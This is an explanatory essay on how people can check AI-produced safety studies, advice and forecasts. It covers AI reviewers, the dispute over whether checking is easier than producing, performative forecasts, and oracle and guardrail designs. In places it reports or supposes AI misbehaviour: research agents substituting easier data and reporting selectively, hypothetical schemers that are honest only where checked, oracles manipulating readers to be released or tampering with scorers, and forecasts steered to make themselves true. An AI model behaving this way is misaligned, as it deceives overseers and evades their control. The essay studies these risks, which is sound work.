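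Another approach is to measure the finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models' loss after the main stage of training and use the results to inform shared safety standards. A program can calculate the loss without information about which findings produced it, and the loss would reflect gains that appear only at full scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that this measure misses later training, which accounted for almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. The company also has to train the model before measuring it, which is too late to keep the finding from its first user, the company itself.

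## Research conclusions that are wrong and believed

Unlike a secret circuit design or a cheaper training method, which matters only if it works, a false report that something is safe does harm only if people believe it. With the best intentions, a company might release an AI model, a regulator might approve a drug or an engineer might restart a reactor because of such a report. Catching the error helps almost everyone, while checking whether a weapon design is correct can help someone who would misuse it. Scientists already have several ways to catch false safety reports, and programs can now do much of the work, but it is still easy to believe that a check has confirmed more than it has.

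### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose an AI system runs a safety study on a new chatbot. It asks the chatbot 3,000 test questions, finds no dangerous answers and concludes that the chatbot is safe.

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot fails on any one use, and suppose that failures are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual standard, a clean result rules out any failure rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. To find the highest rate it leaves open, we solve

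$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

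The study therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with nearly 10,000 dangerous answers in ten million uses. Drug trials have the same problem. If a drug kills one patient in 5,000, there is a 55% chance that it will kill no one in a trial of 3,000 patients. It would then kill about 200 of the first million people to take it.

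Even the 0.1% limit depends on two assumptions. One is that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 questions are 300 questions each worded ten ways, we may learn little more from them than from 300 tests, and the limit could be closer to 1%.

The other assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the study used only short conversations, but 1% of real conversations are very long, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one out of five of these. The overall failure rate is then 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in ten million uses. That is twice the supposed limit, and another million short tests would not reveal the problem.

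Engineers in older industries rarely call a system safe just because it passed its tests. They write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for advanced AI tend to treat a system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout design and construction, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. Nobody can yet give a comparable account of why a language model behaves as it does, so AI developers have to rely on tests more than aircraft makers do.

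### What five checks would find

A reader who doubts the chatbot study could check it in several ways.

| Check | What it takes in | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the code | The original code and data | The reported numbers come from that code and data | Unsuitable data, or a mistake in the code |
| Replication | The same method and fresh data | The result was not peculiar to one sample | A flaw in the method |
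| Withheld cases | The study's predictions, and outcomes its authors have not seen | The conclusion holds for similar new cases | Cases unlike any that people collected |
| Planted errors | Material with known errors added | How often a checker notices errors of that kind | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Review by a second model | The paper, sometimes with code and logs | The second model noticed nothing wrong | Facts missing from the material, and mistakes both models make |

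Re-running the code on the saved answers again gives zero failures in 3,000. This would expose a miscount or an invented number, but it doesn't check the weak point, which is the inference from "no failures in these tests" to "safe". A proof checker such as Lean could confirm the algebra behind the rule of three, but not that the test questions resemble what users will ask.

If a replication with 3,000 fresh questions is also clean, the limit falls to 3/6,000, or 0.05%. But if the second team takes its questions from the same source, it will also leave out the long conversations. A team that writes its own questions is more likely to include them.

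Withheld cases test whether a conclusion applies beyond the examples it was based on. Here, the developer could set aside a random sample of real conversations from a small trial release, including some long ones, and the researchers would have to predict how many contain a dangerous answer. However, the developer can use the sample properly only once. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developer runs 20 separate sets of 3,000 tests and reports only the best, the chance that at least one set has no failures is 64%.

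In a study this large, a program probably judges the chatbot's answers, and it may miss some dangerous ones. The researchers can estimate how often it does by planting 100 answers they know to be dangerous. If the program catches 70, the 0.1% limit from a clean result covers only the failures it can detect, and the limit on all failures rises to 0.1%/0.7, or about 0.14%. That allows up to 14,000 failures in ten million uses. The correction is valid only if real dangerous answers are about as easy to recognise as the planted ones.

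A second model that reads the paper could object that the tests don't support the word "safe", and perhaps ask about long conversations, but only if the paper describes the tests well enough.

### Faults that never reach the paper

Papers by automated research systems sometimes leave out facts a reviewer needs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a task description, run experiments and write a paper. So that the systems could not have seen the answers in training, the researchers invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

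In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used only part of the data supplied or made up easier data, and some of the papers did not disclose this. It had not looked at the test answers.

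Re-running the code from such a study could reproduce the near-perfect score, because the code includes the substitution. Running the method on the data the researchers supplied would expose the problem immediately.

Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. The proper procedure is to choose a method by its results on training and validation data, then measure it once on test data. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked in the same order on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate in 200 trials with the original scores, but chose it 49% of the time with the reversed scores. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

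A system can produce a false safety result by reporting selectively, even if every number it states is correct. For example, it might test 20 versions of a procedure and report only the one with no failures.

The systems also chose tests in odd ways. When Agent Laboratory chose from the datasets on offer, it took the first four on the list in 82% of runs. The AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest datasets 18% of the time without earlier results, and 47% of the time when given the best score so far on each. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system misused its measures deliberately, but an easy test can give false reassurance whatever the reason for choosing it.

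The researchers then had an AI auditor look for four kinds of fault. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers planted some of the faults because these were rare or absent in the systems' own work.

| What the auditor could read | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 51% | 47% | 44% |
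| The paper, code and logs | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better with the same logs. But even a better model can't recover a discarded experiment from a paper that never mentions it.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit the logs and code for AI-generated research. A program can easily check that the files are included. It would be safer if the computer running the experiments kept the log automatically, so that the research system couldn't leave anything out.

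### Mistakes that authors admitted

Most AI reviewers read only the finished paper. Testing how well this works requires papers with confirmed errors.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called SPOT, built from 83 papers in ten fields with 91 errors that their authors had admitted. Of these errors, 32 led to retractions and 59 to published corrections. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error, so a person would have had to read about 16 reports to find one. The researchers counted every other report as false, and thought it very unlikely that many of these were real errors nobody had noticed.

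A year later, models did much better on part of the same collection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%) in a single request, and Google's reviewing tool, which uses the same model many times, found 26 (89.7%).

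Part of the improvement from 21% to 90% comes from differences between the tests. The newer test left out the duplicated images and mislabelled chemicals that o3 had missed. o3 was already strongest on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors when given four attempts. Google also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, although a person checked its decisions. The corrections were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so some of them may have been in its training data. Even so, finding 26 of the 29 errors is a very good result, because the authors and, in many cases, other readers had missed them.

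Google's tool divides a paper into parts and uses the most computing on the hardest ones. Separate agents examine each part with access to the whole paper, and another agent merges their reports and uses web searches to remove invented references. Asking one model many times would be worse. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten possible problems on each attempt and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten attempts, somebody has to read about 100 possible problems to find, on average, one critical error.

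Google offered the tool to authors before the deadlines of two conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed over 4,700 papers. Among the ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a significant gap in their theory (one that took more than an hour to fix). At STOC, where the papers are more mathematical, 12% said so. Only 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of the STOC respondents thought the comments were mostly or entirely factual. An author who knows the paper can dismiss a false objection in a few minutes, but someone at a drug regulator who gets the same list of comments may need days.

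*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a larger collection of real errors, with 717 flaws in 200 mathematical preprints, mostly in numerical analysis. Most of the flaws are ones that authors corrected in later versions. The scoring does not penalise extra reports, which favours models that report a lot. GPT-6 Astra lists about 15 problems per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models. A reviewer that objected to almost everything could do well on such a test, but people would soon stop reading its objections.

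### Errors that researchers planted

Real errors are slow to collect, and the answers may leak into a model's training. Several groups have therefore planted errors in recent papers.

Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) covered eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had the systems review clean copies as well.

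| Study | Subject | Found by the best system | Found by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subjects | 71.6% | 83.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 70.6% | Not given |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81.1% | Not given |

The similar percentages depend partly on how hard the researchers made the tests, so they don't establish that AI reviewers catch about 70% of errors in general. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he made harder ones. Nobody knows how closely any of these sets resembles the mistakes that scientists make. The best single model in each of the three studies was a version of GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

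Combining different models helps a lot because they miss different errors. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors. A developer who wants a second opinion on a safety study should therefore use a different company's model rather than run the same one again.

Giving a reviewer something to check the paper against also helps. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a single request to Claude Opus 4.7 with an agent that used the same model and instructions but could also run code. On astrophysics papers, the single request found 79% of numerical errors and the agent found 91%. Mistakes about what other papers had found were much harder to catch. The reviewer that had to download and read the cited papers caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. On machine learning papers this advantage disappeared, probably because the models already knew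 the literature.

A safety report can also cite an earlier study as showing that a drug doesn't harm the liver when the study found that it does. The report itself may show no sign of the mistake.

Every system missed seven of Litvak's errors, and in all seven he had removed something from the paper. In one case, he removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers should wonder about unreported results, but none of the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers raised this concern. The chatbot study could also have unreported results. If its authors had thrown out an earlier batch of tests in which the chatbot failed, the remaining 3,000 would look exactly as they do now.

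One remedy is to give reviewers a checklist of statements that every safety study must contain, such as how many tests the researchers ran and why they excluded any. A program could check that each statement is present, though it couldn't verify that it is true. An author who forgot to mention a discarded batch of tests would still have to answer a direct question about it.

Planted errors can also be too easy to find if repeating the calculations exposes them. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as using a formula outside the conditions where it applies. For example, a reactor study might calculate correctly from a formula that fails at high temperatures, so re-running the calculations would not reveal the error. The proposal also warns that someone has to verify that each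 planted error is actually wrong, and suggests asking a system to replicate a paper and find its errors at the same time.

### How much a clean review is worth

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 safety studies contain a serious error. A reviewer catches 70% of the flawed studies and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. Of these figures, only the 70% resembles a measured one. The reviewer passes 60 flawed studies and 720 sound ones, so a study that passes still has a 7.7% chance of containing a serious error, down from 20% before the review.

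That improvement is worth the price, since GPT-5.5 reviewed Litvak's papers for about 30 cents each. But the result is an average, and the reviewer catches some kinds of error far more often than others. Suppose 20 of the 200 flawed studies don't report discarded tests, and the reviewer never notices, so it objects to them only as often as to sound studies. Then 18 of the 20 pass. Their share rises slightly, from 2% of all the studies to 2.3% of those that pass, because the review removes a larger share of the studies with other errors.

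False objections are also a problem, because a developer under pressure to release a model may learn to dismiss them, along with the rare objection that matters. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on clean papers, with mathematics the main source of mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues opened their reviewer to the public, and users' likes outnumbered their dislikes by 1.44 to 1. The most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

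All these rates are for honest mistakes, or for planted errors meant to resemble them. Someone who wants a false conclusion to pass can choose an error the check is likely to miss, so the average detection rate may be a very poor guide to whether the check would catch it. Luo and colleagues note that tests have found people can manipulate AI reviewers into giving favourable verdicts. Replication by an independent team is more robust because the team collects its own data and does not have to trust the paper's account of what happened. It is also much slower than a review, and another 3,000 tests would still leave room for thousands of failures.

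### Is checking easier than producing?

Every check in this section depends on people being able to recognise an error, at least once somebody has pointed it out. In item 30 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this will fail for "pivotal acts", meaning actions large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He reasons that if people can't already carry out such an act, an AI's plan for it must rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. In his view, an AI whose plans they could fully understand would be too weak to help. He concludes that if an output is powerful enough to save the world, people can't establish that it is safe by checking it.

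Christiano replied in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, but he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking, and clearly overconfident. He argues that in almost every field of research and development, it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it. It takes a large company years to build a fast computer chip, but a customer can find out whether it works by running programs on it. It is far easier for physicists to tell that quantum mechanics explains their experiments than it was to invent the theory. He adds that judging a machine-learning result often requires more than the paper, such as the code or an independent replication, which fits what Luo and colleagues later found.

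John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that this is not true in general. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. He thinks the usual intuition comes from problems people selected because their solutions are easy to check.

Christiano answers that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand at least six inches high, and somebody brings one that is barely over six inches. You would need precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. This is the cautious guard's policy of refusing whatever it can't show to be safe.

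Wentworth replies that asking again works much less well against an opponent, who will look for a program that seems obviously fine and isn't. He also doubts that reviewing papers is as easy as it seems, since nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano agrees that a flaw can be hard to find, but says that hardly anyone would dare to write papers under that rule either. More importantly, once somebody has found a flaw, other people can usually confirm it quickly. People could therefore use AI systems to search for flaws in the work of other AI systems, and would have to judge only the reported flaws.

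In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood described a map on which the argument fails. The flaw took 11 years to find, but any mathematician could then check Heawood's example.

The review experiments show that AI systems are becoming good at finding errors, as Heawood did. In one paper from the SPOT collection, Google's tool constructed a counterexample to a false claim about abstract spaces that the model had accepted when prompted only once. People could verify the counterexample even if they could not have thought of it themselves, which is the kind of help Christiano has in mind.

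Review by a model helps less when it finds no flaws. We can examine a flaw the model finds, but if it finds none in a safety study, we have nothing comparable to examine, and this is when a false safety report does harm.

The experiments also can't settle the dispute, because every error in them is one that a person admitted, planted or confirmed. Wentworth fears errors that people would fail to recognise even after a correct explanation, and no benchmark of this kind can include those. He also argues that we would mostly miss such errors in everyday life even if they were common, so rarely seeing them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano thinks we can look for milder examples, such as software flaws that take an expert 100 hours to confirm, and says he has not seen convincing ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that if he assumed solutions are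 generally easy to verify, his other views about AI would mostly match Christiano's.

### Which conclusions people can check

The answer may depend on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research on making AI systems do what people intend into three kinds, based on how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a definite measure improved. In "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its new predictions come true, or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have no experiments or proofs to rely on and mostly have to think about the arguments.

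Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking the first two kinds, because science has a good record there. He is less confident about conceptual research, where progress has been less clear and people often fail to agree. AI assistance may not solve this problem. He doubts, for example, that it would let ordinary online workers judge new research in string theory.

A single safety study can contain all three kinds of work. Counting the failures among 3,000 answers is close to number-go-up research, and a program can do it. Testing whether the questions resemble real conversations is normal science, and researchers can do it by comparing them with a sample of real use. If the study also concludes that the chatbot's next version, which will be much more capable, will also be safe, that conclusion depends on an argument about how capable systems behave, because nobody can sample conversations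 with a system that doesn't exist yet.

The experiments with AI reviewers are mainly relevant to the first two kinds. They cover proofs, calculations, citations, and the design and reporting of experiments in a few fields. None measured how often a reviewer catches a false conclusion that a drug, a reactor or an AI system is safe. A reviewer that finds wrong signs in equations may help check such a conclusion, but we can't infer from its detection rate on equations how often it would notice that the wrong tests were run.

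Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. AI systems would do a lot of experimental work on better ways to evaluate AI, including its conceptual research. People could judge both an answer and the process that produced it. They may also learn how far to trust a system on questions they can't check by studying how it behaves on questions they can.

This inference has the same weakness as the chatbot study, because it uses checkable questions to judge performance on different ones. This weakness matters most if the system is what Carlsmith calls a schemer, an AI that seeks power and deliberately hides this. Such a system could do honest work wherever people can check it and mislead them elsewhere, so its record on checkable work would not show whether its other work was honest. Carlsmith therefore wants much stricter evaluation unless developers can rule out scheming.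 Even good evaluation would solve only part of the problem, because it covers only the work a system submits, and a scheming system might withhold its best work.

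## Advice, and answers cut down to a narrow form

Other researchers can repeat a doubtful safety study with fresh questions. Advice is harder to check because it concerns a single decision, and nobody sees what would have happened if the person had decided differently. Suppose a woman with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital tonight, and it advises her to wait until morning. If waiting raises her risk of dying from 1% to 3%, the advice is bad. But about 97 of every 100 women who follow it will survive, and they may well recommend the chatbot.

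With 1,000 such patients in each of two groups, we would expect about 30 deaths in the group given the bad advice and 10 in the other, so a large comparison would probably expose the bad advice. No such comparison exists for a president who asks how to respond to a missile launch.

The effect of advice also depends on the user, who may leave out an important symptom, misunderstand the reply or ignore it. A guard that checks only the reply misses these problems.

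### Good medical answers, poor decisions

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as whether to call an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models, while the control group used whatever sources they liked.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
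|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

In one trial, people who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and did worse at identifying the condition. According to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions. Testing the models alone would have greatly overstated how much their medical knowledge helped people in use. The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts.

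*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on helping patients through medical procedures. Giving the models the complete official procedure reduced errors overall, but made six of the seven more likely to move the patient to the next step too early. Every step in such an answer can be medically correct even if the timing is wrong.

Doctors are better placed to judge a model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an experiment with 46 physicians, help from a model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The experiment also bears on one possible mechanical check, blocking any medical answer that lacks a supporting citation. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong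 advice only 35% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so other differences between the answers may explain part of these effects. Still, requiring citations could make the wrong answers that pass the check more persuasive.

Advice can also have no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with either a chatbot or another participant about a decision that affected other people. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither the chatbot's advice nor the other participant's changed what they did.

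### Models in simulated nuclear crises

The evidence on decisions about war comes from games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models made decisions rather than advising anyone, so the study is only indirect evidence about advice.

The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally, the program replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

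No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war, its median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have concluded it was cautious.

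Reports give different figures for nuclear use. Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. Both may be right if the first figure counts games and the second counts sides. Payne's rates for the separate models imply that 32 of the 42 sides (76%) used such weapons, and those sides could have been spread over 20 of the 21 games (95%). King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% to threats.

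The rules probably raised all these numbers. Territory moved towards whichever side took the more aggressive action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a player who held back tended to lose. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites other work in which rewording the prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. League and Dawson ran their own wargame with AI players, and they say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody knows what causes the escalation.

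We can't use the medical trial or the crisis games to calculate how often a model's advice would lead to a real catastrophe. The trial's patients were imaginary, and the games had no human leader who might have rejected a model's plan.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast is a kind of advice, and we can usually check it by waiting. But a forecast can turn out to be accurate because it caused the harm it predicted. If a trusted AI system announces that a bank is about to collapse, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

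Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. That influence can make the prediction more or less likely to come true. A recommendation system that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and they fill the road.

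*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for the self-fulfilling kind. Let *p* be the probability of an event if nobody publishes a forecast, *q* the published forecast, and α a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly people react. The probability after publication is

$$\alpha q + (1-\alpha)p$$

If the chance of a bank run is 5% and α is 0.8, a forecast of 90% raises it to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%. The forecast's effect on the outcome reduces its error from 85 percentage points to 17. In this model, only a forecast of the original 5% is exactly accurate.

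A real panic may have a tipping point. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 20%, so the chance of a run stays at 5%. If the forecast is above 50%, they panic, and the chance is 98%. Between those two forecasts, the chance rises in a straight line as the forecast rises.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 35% | 51.5% |
| 60% | 98% |
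| 98% | 98% |

Now the forecasts of 5% and 98% are both perfectly accurate, as is one of about 27%. In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one accurate forecast always exists if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. Their result doesn't guarantee that such a forecast is a good one to publish.

Rewarding accuracy can make matters worse. A common penalty for forecasters is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The average penalty is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.0196 for the forecast of 98%, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A system trained to minimise this penalty would do better by causing the run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

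Comparing past forecasts with outcomes would not expose the problem, because events forecast at 98% would happen 98% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of forecasts that match outcomes perfectly but explain none of the variation in them. The comparison would also penalize useful warnings. If a regulator reads that a bank run is likely and rescues the bank in time, the forecast would be counted as wrong because the warning helped prevent the run.

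These forecasts are hard to classify as either dangerous truths or dangerous falsehoods. The forecast of 98% becomes true because people believe it, so a fact-checker would reach one verdict before publication and a different one a week later.

### Counting the possible answers

Designers can restrict the system to a few answers and examine each one in advance, instead of predicting what readers will do with any possible text. An answer of *n* bits, or binary digits, can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> values.

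| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time to review them all at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 2 years without a break |
| 30 bits | About 1 billion | 2,000 years |
| One page of English | About 10<sup>903</sup> | |

The last row assumes 3,000 characters at about one bit per character, which is close to Claude Shannon's estimate for English. In principle, a table of verdicts could serve as an exact guard for answers of limited length, and people could write that table for answers of up to about ten bits.

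Suppose a hospital has two licensed antibiotics, and its doctors consider either one acceptable for an outbreak. They ask an AI system which to use and commit in advance to following its answer. They don't have to understand the system's reasoning or trust its motives, because even a malicious system could do no worse than choose the less effective of two drugs they were already willing to prescribe.

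"Is this reactor safe to restart?" is also a yes/no question, but a false "yes" could be disastrous. The operators could make the risk tolerable by asking only after their own engineers have approved the restart, and treating the answer as a possible veto. The answer could then change the outcome only by keeping the reactor off, which would lose some electricity.

Short answers can still be harmful. A hostile group with ten candidate weapon designs needs only a four-bit answer to learn which one works. Approval in advance therefore depends on who is asking and what they will do with each answer. Answers also add up, since twenty yes/no answers can convey as much information as one 20-bit answer.

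### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong has studied making answers safer both by changing what the system is rewarded for and by limiting what it can say. He uses "oracle" to mean an AI system that only answers questions, whereas Christiano uses it to mean a judge. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that some answer would persuade its readers to release the system, and that the system would give that answer if doing so increased its reward.

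Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare, and the oracle can't predict it.
3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle accordingly.
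4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. For the bank with a tipping point, it would answer 5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on the answers people read. For the same company, an oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers people read would do best by predicting 10.5, which would raise the profit by 75% and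 match it exactly (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

The design has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the system erases 1% of its answers, people must ask a million questions to produce 10,000 training examples. People must also find the correct answer to each of those 10,000 questions. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer, and nobody may put the same question to another oracle in the meantime. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasure happens only inside the system's planning model. This avoids wasting answers, but makes the oracle's predictions depend on how good that model is.

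Critics in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argue that the design shifts the difficulty to the automatic scorer, which has to withstand possible tampering by a very capable system. People can't look at the erased answers to check for tampering. The oracle must also care only about its current reward, because one that wanted similar systems to succeed later might still try to escape.

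In 2019 Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. One entry proposed asking which posts would be the most popular on an AI safety forum in some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. Researchers could then read their own future work early. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were of this kind, asking it to predict what people would have achieved if they had done the work. But as a commenter pointed out, another AI might have written some of those future posts to manipulate people, and an accurate oracle would include them in its answer.

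An oracle that accurately predicted next year's virology papers would also predict any that described a dangerous new pathogen. Armstrong's design removes a motive for manipulation, but it doesn't stop the oracle from giving a true answer that is dangerous in itself.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. Here people always read the answer, and the oracle gets its reward afterwards.

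In the contest post, Armstrong imagines choosing among a million research projects on AI safety. The oracle names one, and people fund it along with another picked at random. After a year, they reward the oracle if they think its choice did better, so they don't have to define success in advance. With a million options, the answer is about 20 bits long, but a funder who would accept any project on the list doesn't need to review every possible outcome.

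The oracle's choice may still be self-fulfilling, since a project it endorses could attract better staff and be judged more leniently. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. Hiding the oracle's choice from the judges would also help.

A commenter on the contest raised a harder problem. If one project on the list would prevent the release of a hostile AI, and the oracle expects that AI to reward it generously, the oracle will recommend a different project. Every answer on the list looked harmless, but people had not considered the harm of failing to choose the right one.

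Using several oracles to get longer answers can also undo the protection of keeping each answer short. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. If they can't verify the first half before they get the second, each oracle may contribute half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would ask for the second half only after checking and rewarding the first.

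### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep long answers and have a second kind of system estimate their danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed act violates a safety rule, under any plausible reading of the rule, and block the act if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

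Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea mathematically. If a company wrote "this drug is safe", their system would record that the company wrote it, then estimate from all the evidence whether the drug is safe. Its training would use a fixed collection of data and never reward it for what its predictions cause, so training would not teach it to start a bank run to improve its score. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code would choose among them by rules that people can inspect. For the bank, those rules could select the 5% forecast.

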